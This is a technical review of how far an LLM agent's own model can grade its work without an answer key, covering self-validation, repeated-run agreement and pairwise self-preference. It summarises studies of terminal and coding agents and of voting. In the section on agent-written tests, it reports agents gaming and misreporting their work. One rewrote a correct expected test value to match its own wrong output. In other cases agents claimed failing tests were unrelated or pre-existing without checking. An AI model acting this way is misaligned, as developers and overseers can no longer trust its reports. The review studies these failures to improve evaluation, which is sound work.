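# Self-Preference and Self-Consistency as Substitutes for Ground-Truth Grading of LLM Agents

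## The problem: improving an agent without an answer key

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task in a loop. It reads the task, reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a file editor or a web search, reads the result, and continues until it delivers a final output. The harness is the set of prompts, skills (written instructions for particular kinds of work), tools and workflow code that the model needs to do this. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A configuration is one particular choice of model and harness.

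In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use, and 14 of those teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training. For these 14, improving the agent mostly means editing the harness and checking whether the edit helped. The standard check is to grade the agent's work against known answers. Self-grading methods use the agent's own model as the grader instead, which raises the question of how far a developer can trust its grades.

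Suppose a small company has used a coding agent on a hundred tasks. Each attempt left a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observations and final output. A developer is considering three changes to the harness: an instruction to run the tests before finishing, a script that locates the project's build tools, and a rule that keeps the agent's messages short. The developer can rerun the agent on the same tasks with each change in turn. Each new attempt, called a rollout, produces a new trajectory. The developer then has four sets of trajectories, one from the current harness and one from each change, but no record of which attempts succeeded.

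The rule about short messages comes from a real case. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added one to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several weeks of internal testing beforehand, with no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. While investigating users' complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and it withdrew the rule on April 20. Two other changes had hurt quality in the preceding weeks. The software developer Simon Willison attributed the problems to the harness, not the models (Willison (2026)). Anthropic missed the problem with the rule at first even though it had graded tests, which the developer with four unmarked piles doesn't have.

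### What a validation set does, and why teams seldom have one

A validation set is a collection of tasks with ground truth, meaning a grade that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as one based on a known answer or an official test suite. The developer runs every configuration on it and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. That score tends to overstate the configuration's performance because the developer picked it for being high, so a careful team also keeps a held-out set of separate tasks with ground truth, used only to measure the result. Scores on both sets still vary by chance. If an agent passes about 60% of tasks, its measured rate on a hundred tasks, tried once each, has a standard error of roughly five percentage points, so a drop as small as the one in Claude Code could easily go unnoticed.

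Of the 20 teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. The other five had built one, but only one of them had started from scratch with expert labels. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the respondents who described their evaluation methods had people check the outputs, and 52% used a model as a grader, often alongside human checks. These proportions are rough because the sample drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and the data stop in November 2025.

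*Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty that developers can rarely collect a validation set that matches the work an agent will do after an update, because nobody has those tasks yet. One of the interviewed teams served clients who each had proprietary tools and localised dialogue, so a test set for one client would not have worked for the next. Expert grading is also slow, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling data. Feedback from real use can come late too, as it did for the team behind an agent for insurance approvals, which learned of the agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

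Some tasks have no single right answer. Experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, as Anthropic notes in its evaluation guide, and the correct answer can change as the underlying material changes. Even answers that look exact can be graded wrongly. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the grading and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

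These difficulties can be overstated. The same guide argues that teams delay building evaluations because they think they need hundreds of tasks, when 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures are a good start. That seems right for an agent early in development, when most edits have large effects, but the guide recommends larger and harder sets for mature agents. Code is also easier to grade than work in most fields, because compilers and test suites can check it quickly. In the hundred-task example, any task that came with good tests already has an answer key, but a request to explain a bug or propose a design does not.

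### The problem stated formally

Pan, Liu and colleagues write $t$ for a task, $h$ for a harness and $\tau$ for the trajectory that results when the agent attempts $t$ with $h$. A utility function $U(t,\tau)$ measures how good the trajectory is. The aim is the harness

$$h^\star = \arg\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\;\tau\sim \mathrm{solve}(h,t)}\big[U(t,\tau)\big],$$

that is, the one with the highest average utility over future tasks and over the luck of individual attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, state almost the same objective, with the model held fixed and a scoring function $r(\tau,x)$ where $U$ stands above. The practical difference is large. Kim and colleagues have a scorer they can run, and they select harnesses by validation performance. In the label-free setting, where the developer uses no ground truth while improving the agent, nobody can observe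 $U$.

Someone also has to decide what $U$ rewards. Kim and colleagues compared candidate harnesses from one optimisation run on 300 question-answering tasks, with 128 attempts per task. One harness had the best average success on a single attempt, but a different one solved the most tasks at least once. Users who see only one attempt care about average success, while a team collecting solutions for later training may care more about how many tasks the agent can solve at least once.

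Lacking $U$, the developer averages a model-made signal over past tasks and maximises that. This makes two substitutions, past tasks for future tasks and the signal for utility. Extra rollouts reduce the error due to chance, but they do nothing about a grader that leans in one direction. To see when the leaning matters, let $\bar U(h)$ be the true average utility of harness $h$ on the past tasks, and suppose that the signal averages $\bar U(h)+b(h)$, where $b(h)$ is the net error in that harness's favour. Given enough rollouts, the developer correctly prefers a better harness $A$ to a worse harness $B$ exactly when

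$$\bar U(A)-\bar U(B) \;>\; b(B)-b(A).$$

Grading both harnesses far too leniently does not change which one is chosen if the leniency is equal, but a small error that falls mostly on one harness can reverse the choice. The rule about short messages could cause such an error if terse reports gave the grader less evidence of failure.

### Three signals from the agent's own model

The signals that stand in for $U$ are all forms of LLM judging, in which a language model grades or compares outputs. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes an LLM judge as $\hat y = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the context that the judge receives with it, and $\hat y$ is the verdict. A pointwise judge gives one output an absolute grade, while a pairwise judge compares two outputs. In self-grading, the model that acts as $J_{\text{LLM}}$ also produced $x$.

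In **self-validation**, the model itself judges whether a single trajectory completed its task, so the judgment is pointwise. For the coding agent, the model would read the bug report, the commands the agent ran and their output, and decide whether the patch fixes the bug. Pan, Liu and colleagues also ask the model to flag wrong tool calls, false assumptions and premature stopping.

**Self-consistency** is agreement among several rollouts of the same task by the same configuration. When each rollout ends in a short answer $a_i$, a program can find the most consistent answer without a judge by counting matches, as $\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) point out that this works only when the answers come from a fixed set; open-ended text would need some measure of whether two outputs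 agree. Agent outputs often need such a measure too, because two good patches for one bug seldom match line by line. Pan, Liu and colleagues therefore have the model compare the rollouts and look for consequential disagreements in plans, tool sequences or final answers, which means that self-consistency also depends on an LLM judge.

In **pairwise self-preference**, the model chooses the better of two trajectories it produced itself. To compare two harnesses, the developer pairs their trajectories task by task, has the model choose from each pair, and adds up the results. Pan, Liu and colleagues combine all three signals in a method they call Retrospective Harness Optimization.

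Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a decoding method, a way to get better final answers from a model, for arithmetic and commonsense questions. LLM judges spread from 2023 with the work on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

### Diagnosing, selecting and ranking

Developers ask three different jobs of these signals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

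Diagnosing a run means finding out what went wrong in it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides this work into whether the agent failed, why it failed and when the failure became inevitable. The last part is hard because a trajectory can have hundreds of steps, and a single early decision may have caused the failure. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), even powerful models can be unreliable when prompted to find that step in a long trajectory. A model may therefore be right that the coding agent failed but wrong about the reason. Its judgment is still enough to discard the patch, but a harness edit based on the wrong reason will fix the wrong thing.

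Selecting means choosing one answer from several attempts at the same task. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it separately from diagnosis, using ten judge models on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. To test selection, the judge picked the best of ten responses. To test diagnosis, it wrote a critique and the original model revised its response, in a cycle repeated up to nine times. The judges were competitive with specialised scoring models at selection. But for every judge that could write critiques, the revised responses scored lower on average than the better of two simpler options, letting the judge pick from ten responses or taking the model's default response. A test of selection alone would not have shown this weakness. These judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and current models may well write better critiques.

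Ranking means deciding which configuration is better over many tasks, and the distribution of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose harness A truly passes 60 of 100 tasks and harness B passes 64. One grader makes only five mistakes in 200 verdicts, but all five are false passes (incorrect results accepted as correct) for A. It scores A at 65 and B at 64, so it picks the wrong harness. Another grader makes 40 mistakes, a fifth of its verdicts, with ten false passes and ten false rejections for each harness. The errors cancel, so it scores A at 60 and B at 64 and picks the right one.

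*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) found this gap in practice. It compared 48 judge set-ups by how well each reproduced a human ranking of 63 systems, and the better judges of single responses were not always the better rankers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models re-judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses that already had a human vote. Two of the judges agreed only weakly with the votes on individual pairs (Cohen's kappa of 0.27 and 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), yet both put the nine systems in nearly the same order as the voters did (rank correlation of 0.89). Both studies concern chat responses from different models. Variants of one agent are likely to differ less, so the figures may not transfer, but the arithmetic of uneven errors still applies.

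### Two meanings of "self-preference"

Researchers use "self-preference" to mean either a signal or a bias. Pan, Liu and colleagues use it for the signal a model produces when it compares two of its own trajectories and chooses the better one. Elsewhere in the literature on LLM judges, it usually means self-preference bias, in which a judge favours an output because it is its own, beyond what the output's quality warrants. Han and Kim use it in this second sense when they review reports of judges that favour their own responses and those of sibling models.

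The bias does not necessarily affect the signal. When the same model produced both trajectories, a uniform bonus for its own work adds equally to $b(A)$ and $b(B)$ and cancels out of the inequality. The bonus does not cancel when the two configurations use different models and one of those models is the judge. It may also fail to cancel with a single model, if one harness elicits more of the style that the judge scores higher.

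## Asking the agent to check a single run

Self-validation takes the least compute of the three signals because it needs only one trajectory. Under a typical prompt, from the judge benchmark *AJ-Bench* (2026), the model reads the trajectory neutrally, looks for errors and inconsistencies, writes an explanation, and then gives a verdict of true or false.

A model that only reads the record is limited to the evidence the agent gathered. If the agent's workspace still exists, the model can collect more. After the coding agent patches a bug, rereading the bug report may turn up a forgotten requirement, but it adds no new facts, and a model that misread the report once may misread it again. Listing files or querying a running service does add facts, such as whether an output file exists. Running the project's existing tests checks the patch against other developers' idea of correct behaviour,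 which the model can't supply by itself. Running a test that the agent wrote shows what the code does, but the model still chose what counts as correct.

A check is evidence only about what it reached. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) treats a check that never reached its target as "unknown" rather than as a pass or a fail. In one case, a model editing pytest, a Python testing tool, deleted the return value of a function that pytest runs at startup, so the selected tests never began. A passing check can also mislead. In Django, a web framework, calling `flush()` on an output wrapper failed to send buffered text onward. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B put a flush inside the wrapper's `write()` method and left `flush()` itself broken. The patch passed the project's official test, which writes, flushes, writes again and then checks whether any flush occurred. The patch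 also crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no flush method, which had worked before.

### Ten terminal agents check their own work

The most direct measurement of self-validation comes from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026). Luo, Wei and colleagues ran ten models on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1, three times each. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and six versions of Qwen. All used the same simple harness, which gives the model a terminal and never tells it to verify its work.

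To evaluate the agent's checks, the researchers had to know whether a solution was correct when the agent began checking it. Three LLM judges, who did not see the official grades, read each trajectory and marked the tool call that produced the first solution complete enough to submit, whether or not it was correct. The judges also recorded whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result. A majority vote settled most disagreements. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment, stopped at the marked call, and ran the official grader on the result. About 98% of the replays gave a valid grade. The official grade at the end of the run showed whether the agent had fixed any error in that first solution.

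In one run, GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof in Coq, a proof-checking language, that addition gives the same result in either order. The agent compiled the proof, read an error message about the base case, rewrote that part and compiled it again successfully. Its solution was complete, with both gaps in the proof filled, but the official grader rejected the replayed file. The run counts as an incorrect solution with a detected and repaired error.

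| Question | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| If the solution was incorrect, did the check expose an error? | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| If the check exposed an error, was the solution incorrect? | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| If the solution was correct, did it pass the check? | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| If the solution passed the check, was it correct? | 51.52% | 30–67% |
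| If the check exposed a real error, did the agent repair it? | 49.36% | 24–76% |

Checking helped: on average, 32% of first complete solutions were correct, against 57% of final ones. But the agents missed nearly four in ten incorrect solutions, and a solution that passed the check was correct only about half the time. The stronger models did not catch more of their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50%, Opus 4.8 caught 58%, and the small Qwen3.5-9B, which was right far less often, caught 70%. This is probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes, although Luo and colleagues did not test this. The stronger models were much better at fixing their errors.

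These rates cover the first round of checks, so they don't show how reliable an agent's last check is. They also slightly overstate how well the agents did, because the judges counted an error as exposed whenever the command output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it at first. The judges made mistakes too. On 20 trajectories that people had reviewed, each judge's full set of labels was right 77% to 87% of the time.

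The researchers then trained three of the Qwen models on a stronger model's checks and repairs of solutions that the weaker model had written. Success on TerminalBench2.1 rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training can therefore improve checking, but this method still needed labels because it kept only runs that the official grader had passed.

### What a pass is worth

The figure of 51.52% depends heavily on how often the agents were right to begin with. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of solutions that are correct before the check. If correct solutions pass with probability $s$ and incorrect ones with probability $f$, Bayes' rule gives

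$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

In the terminal study, $s$ was about 0.90 and $f$ about 0.39. Suppose that 31 of 100 solutions are correct, close to the study's average. About 28 of those 31 pass, and so do about 27 of the 69 incorrect ones, so a passing solution is correct 51% of the time. If 80 of the 100 are correct, 72 of them pass along with about 8 incorrect ones, and a passing solution is correct 90% of the time, even though $s$ and $f$ haven't changed. The table extends the calculation and also shows how often an error report is right, using a false-alarm rate of 10%.

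| Correct before the check | Correct, given a pass | Incorrect, given an error report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 31% | 51% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 24% |

An error report is stronger evidence than a pass, because it multiplies the odds that a solution is incorrect by about six (0.61/0.10), while a pass multiplies the odds that it is correct by about 2.3 (0.90/0.39). But error reports are less reliable when the agent is usually right. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, four in ten error reports would be false alarms. Consistent with this, error reports in the study were right 99% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, which began with 12% of its solutions correct, and 85% of the time for Opus 4.8, which began with 49%.

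The table assumes that the error rates stay fixed as agents improve, but the results for GPT-5.5 cast doubt on this. If an agent missed half of its errors, as GPT-5.5 did, then at a base rate of 80% a run that passed would have an 88% chance of being correct, only slightly less than the 90% in the table. The larger problem is that a developer without an answer key doesn't know the base rate $p$. An agent that is right on 31% of tasks would pass itself on about 55% of them, so its pass rate is a poor estimate of its accuracy, even for a single configuration. Labelling a few dozen runs would at least give a rough estimate of $p$.

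### Tests that the agent wrote

Coding agents often base their verdict on tests they have just written, and two studies from late 2026 found these tests surprisingly uninformative. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 consecutive requests from real Python projects. Agents started each request from the code they had left after the previous one, and hidden tests graded every submission. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. The failure rate on the hidden tests for the request was 8.6% across all submissions and 8.3% for those that followed a passing test run.

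*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, and still passed 45.2% of the time when the agent's last test failed. The rate across all stages was 50.4%.

A pass multiplied the odds of being correct by about 1.04 in the first study and 1.1 in the second, far below the 2.3 for the terminal agents. The timing of the check probably explains much of the gap. Luo and colleagues graded each solution before the agent had repaired anything, whereas the two coding studies graded the agent's final submission. By then the agent had fixed many of the errors its tests could expose, and most of the remaining errors were ones its tests missed. A developer with saved trajectories is in the same position as the coding studies, since those runs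 have already been through the agent's own checks.

A fresh review may not help much either. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished implementations, half of them correct, and let the models write and run tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The set was hard because the agents that wrote the incorrect implementations had already failed to catch the errors. Most of the reviews were also of other models' code.

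A good test needs an input that would expose the error and the right answer for that input. Agents seem to struggle more with getting the right answer. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation task in which Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in its code and its expected test results. Its tests passed, but four of five benchmark checks failed. In another task, Kimi K3 wrote a correct expected value for the stress in a material, then replaced it with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

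Some tests don't check the part of the work that is in doubt. *VerifierBench* (2026), in which agents write programs to grade other solutions, calls this "confirmatory self-testing". For 8 of the 16 flawed graders it examined, the agent had tried only solutions that the grader's unjustified rule already allowed. One grader rejected valid patches to certain files, and the agent had never tested it on a patch to any of those files.

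Tests can also wrongly reject good work. When four models in the *BOBA* study wrote tests from the specification alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites. *REAgent* (2026) reports that, with plain prompting, 13% of model-written tests behaved correctly when run against the known fix. Its more guided method raised this to between 23% and 46%.

Agents can test programs well when they have a correct solution to compare against. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that agents given a problem statement and one reference solution came within 1.7 percentage points of official test suites on the bugs those suites catch, and found hundreds of faulty programs that the official suites had accepted. This suggests that agents can devise demanding inputs, but a reference solution is ground truth, which a developer without labels doesn't have.

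Even weak tests may be useful while the agent is still working. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote tests first and then revised both the tests and the code. GPT-5-mini solved 78% of tasks this way, compared with 61% using a standard coding harness. Most of the remaining failures passed the agent's own final tests, so the tests were a poor way to grade the code they had helped improve.

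Asking an agent to write more tests has little effect on how many issues it solves. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 72% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 98% and solved 63%. Telling models to write more or fewer test files changed the number of solved issues by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the files contained far more statements that print a value, which the model must then judge for itself, than statements that compare a value with an expected one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was about four to one.

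An accurate error report would be useful even if it didn't explain the error. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their missed errors in one round. False alarms did little damage. When the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random, the work was still correct after about 98% of the needless repair rounds.

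### Checking the result or the whole run

A judge can read the full trajectory or only the final result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that grading for computer-use agents usually depends on the final state of the machine and ignores how the agent got there. In customer support, a refund for the right amount looks the same whether or not the agent confirmed that the customer was eligible.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used this kind of case to measure what a judge misses. A script that always follows the correct procedure produced 100 clean runs of a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing a single step in a clean one. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed exactly the same, for example when the script skipped the eligibility check.

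A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type, but flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Both seeing the steps and being told to check them mattered. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

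Giving the model the full record did not make it check the reply against the steps. In each of 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four sentences containing an invented promise or claim to an otherwise correct reply. The step-by-step judge caught one of these sentences in all eight runs that included it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. It accepted, with a stated confidence of 0.92, a false statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription. A developer who wants the final reply verified probably needs to ask for that separately.

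The perfect score on the 200 faults also overstates how well self-validation works, because a script had produced the runs and each contained only one planted fault. In a smaller trial, the same model acted as the agent for 60 runs and then judged them. A rule-based checker, which could not detect every kind of fault, found problems in 13. The model's step-by-step review flagged six of those 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, taken no further action, and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The model was Qwen2.5, an older one, and current models may do better.

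The full record also lets a judge use hindsight, which matters most for diagnosis. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge scored an agent's decision to open a microwave at 0.20 when it could see only the run so far. The score rose to 0.76 when the judge could see the whole run, including the later step of heating a mug.

A coding agent's trajectory can show that its explanation for a failure is unsupported. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had run the test on the original code in only 23 of those. A judge that sees only the patch and the closing message would get a plausible explanation without the record of whether the agent had checked it.

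The trajectory contains only the evidence the agent gathered. After a failed stage, the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time, so the record of the next stage seldom contains any mention of it. The two Kimi K3 cases show the same limit. A judge reading the full trajectory could see the model overwrite a correct expected value, but would have much more trouble detecting the misread material parameter, because the code, tests and results in that case all agree with one another.

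## Comparing repeated runs of the same task

In a second rollout, Kimi K3 might have read the material parameter correctly and reached a different result, which would have exposed the earlier misreading. Differences like this make self-consistency, or agreement among repeated runs, informative. But if Kimi K3 misreads the parameter the same way in every rollout, the runs will agree on a wrong result.

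### What a majority vote can do

A majority vote returns the answer that the most runs gave. Suppose a task has only two possible answers, the agent gives the correct one with probability $p$, and three runs are independent. The vote is correct when at least two of the three runs are:

$$P(\text{vote correct}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

The vote is correct 64.8% of the time if $p$ is 60%, but only 35.2% of the time if $p$ is 40%. With eleven runs, these figures become 75% and 25%. Voting makes the more common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct.

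When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote with less than half of the runs, as long as it gets more votes than each wrong answer. Suppose the agent gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. With three runs and ties broken at random, the correct answer wins 48% of the time, and with enough runs it almost always wins. Now suppose the correct answer still comes up 40% of the time, but one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time and three others 5% each. The correct answer wins 41% of three-run votes, but its chance of winning falls towards zero as the number of runs grows.

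*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right only 30% of the time. It also reports that voting over 40 attempts raised the PaLM-540B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with a single attempt to 74.4%.

The probability $p$ is specific to each task, and an agent's average accuracy doesn't show how $p$ varies across tasks. One agent might be right 60% of the time on every task, and voting would raise its accuracy. Another might always solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 and repeat the same wrong answer on each of the other 40. Its average is also 60%, but voting wouldn't improve its accuracy.

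### Deciding whether two runs agree

Even short answers can be hard to match, since "Pasek and Paul" and "Pasek & Paul" are different strings. For free text, Universal Self-Consistency has a model read all the outputs and judge which is most consistent with the rest. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a related design for solving visual puzzles. Several agents each describe the pattern they see, and another agent reads all the descriptions, so it can consider a good idea even if only a minority proposed it. Both designs depend on an LLM judge.

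Programs can be compared more objectively because a computer can run them. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) argues for comparing their behaviour instead of their text. *CoSPlay* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate programs, first keeps those that pass the most model-written tests. It then has the model generate random valid inputs, runs each remaining program on them, and groups programs whose outputs all match. The inputs need no expected outputs, so the model can skip the part of test-writing that agents seem to find hardest. Correct programs should all fall into one group, while wrong ones usually fall into different groups, and each extra input makes it less likely that two different wrong programs match by chance. But two programs based on the same misreading of the task can match on every input. According to *Semantic Voting* (2026), the AlphaCode system already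 grouped programs by their outputs in 2022, with up to a million candidates.

Patches to a large project are harder to compare this way, because they may change behaviour that no simple input reaches. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) compares patches without running them. The method makes four attempts at a software task and feeds each finished patch back through the model. It records how the model routes the quarter of each patch's tokens that were least predictable to it. It then submits the patch whose routing pattern is, on average, most like those of the others. This requires access to the model's internals, which developers using commercial models seldom have.

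Repeated runs can also be compared by what the agent did. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured whether repeated runs called the same tools, in the same order, with the same arguments. Agreement averaged 0.87 out of 1 on tools and their order, and 0.69 on arguments. When runs agreed closely on tools and order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they did not. Agreement on arguments had no significant relation to correctness, which seems plausible since an agent can phrase the same search in several ways.

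### Voting compared with filtering

Agreement can be used as a vote, which gives an answer to every task, or as a filter, which keeps an answer only when all the runs agree. In the earlier example of a task with two possible answers and $p$ at 60%, three runs all agree 28% of the time. When they agree, they are correct 77% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the vote. The filter gives no answer in the 72% of cases where the runs disagree.

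*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared the two uses on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two documents. The agent's three tools searched for document titles, retrieved a document's text and submitted an answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times, making 8,000 runs. Mehta then sampled smaller sets of these runs to see what results a developer would have got with three or more attempts.

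| Model | One run | Vote of three | Vote of ten | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting over three runs added 0 to 2 percentage points to accuracy. Filtering raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only about one point for Gemini 3 Pro. The filter also discarded many correct answers. Claude answered about 82 of 100 questions correctly with a single run, but the filter kept only about 54 correct answers.

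Answer matching probably caused some of that loss. The table implies that when Claude's three runs did not all agree, about 71% of those runs were still correct. If every correct answer had the same wording, at most two of three disagreeing runs (67%) could be correct, so some of the "disagreements" must have been between different wordings of a right answer. A better matching rule would have let the filter keep more questions.

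Mehta attributes the weak results of voting to systematic errors by the agents. An early wrong action, such as searching for the wrong person, commits a run to a wrong path, and the agent often makes the same mistake when it tries again. Depending on the model, agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions, meaning the ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions and the most common answer was incorrect. Such questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which fits with Llama gaining the most from voting.

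Gemini's result is harder to explain. Its three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of questions, compared with roughly 7% for each of the other models. Yet it was consistently wrong on 9% of questions, no more than Claude. Gemini apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Variation in its actions was a much better warning of errors than variation in its answers. It was right on 86.5% of questions where it used one or two sequences of actions, and on 41.2% where it used four or more. A developer who tested the filter only on the other three models would have greatly overestimated how well it would work on Gemini.

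#### How much of the signal is just difficulty

Agents tend to be both consistent and correct on easy questions, so agreement may partly measure how easy a question is. To check this, Mehta grouped questions by the average accuracy of all four models. Across all questions, the accuracy gap between those a model answered consistently and those it answered inconsistently ranged from 18 to 45 points. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap fell to 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and it vanished for Claude, which got nearly all of them right whether or not its answers were consistent.

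On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models, so consistent runs were more often wrong. Grading caused part of this reversal. One annotator found that about 30% of the consistent "errors" were correct answers worded differently, and the rest were real mistakes that the agent repeated. Under a more lenient scoring rule, the gap was positive again for all four models.

Agreement between runs predicts correctness partly because runs agree more often on easy tasks, where answers are more likely to be right. That part of the signal helps in deciding which answers to trust, but it can't help tell two harnesses apart, because both attempt the same tasks.

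#### Stated confidence and single runs

Asking the model how sure it is takes much less compute than rerunning it, but it worked poorly. On 100 questions, with three of the models, Mehta asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each run. Mehta compared these ratings with agreement among runs using AUROC, which here is the chance that a signal marks a randomly chosen failure as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. Agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Combining the two did no better than agreement alone. Even the scores for agreement are modest, and many wrong answers would go undetected.

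The 8,000 runs also show how unreliable a single run per task can be. Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question for each model and ranked the four models by accuracy. In 29.3% of the draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs, even though every run was graded against an answer key. The rankings changed because some of the models were very close, with Claude and GPT-5 two points apart and Llama and Gemini one and a half. Two versions of one harness may well be just as close, so the developer with a single rollout per task and harness could pick the wrong one by chance, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

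All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the evidence comes from short factual questions. Mehta also ran the agents on 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each. The models kept the same consistency ranking, measured by how much the number of steps varied between runs. But success rates were available for only ten of those tasks, too few to show whether agreement predicts a working patch.

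### Rescuing a correct minority

A vote discards a correct answer whenever a wrong one is more popular. A judge that reads the reasoning behind each answer might notice that the minority is right. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining the judge's opinion with the vote count. The study used 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks and 81,390 pools of eight candidate answers, each with its written reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated the candidates and then, in a separate call, ranked the eight pieces of reasoning in each pool from best to worst without seeing the corresponding answers.

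The combined rule gives more weight to votes that the judge ranked higher. In a pool of $k$ candidates, the one at rank $i$, counting from zero, gets the weight

$$w_i = (k-i)^t,$$

and the answer with the largest total wins. The exponent $t$ sets the judge's influence. At $t=0$ every vote counts equally, which is a plain majority vote. At $t=2$, eight candidates get weights of 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If two candidates share the correct answer and the judge ranks them first and second, they total 113 and beat six candidates with the same wrong answer, which total 91. At $t=5$ the top-ranked candidate outweighs all the others together, so the judge alone decides.

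A single candidate was right 42.5% of the time, the majority vote 63.8%, and the judge's top choice 69.0%. Combining votes with ranks gave between 70.8% and 71.0% for $t$ from 2 to 4. The combination did best because the vote and the judge tend to fail on different questions. When between an eighth and five-eighths of a question's candidates were correct, the judge's top choice beat the vote by 7.9 points. When more than five-eighths but not all were correct, the vote was already reliable, and the judge's choice was 3.2 points worse.

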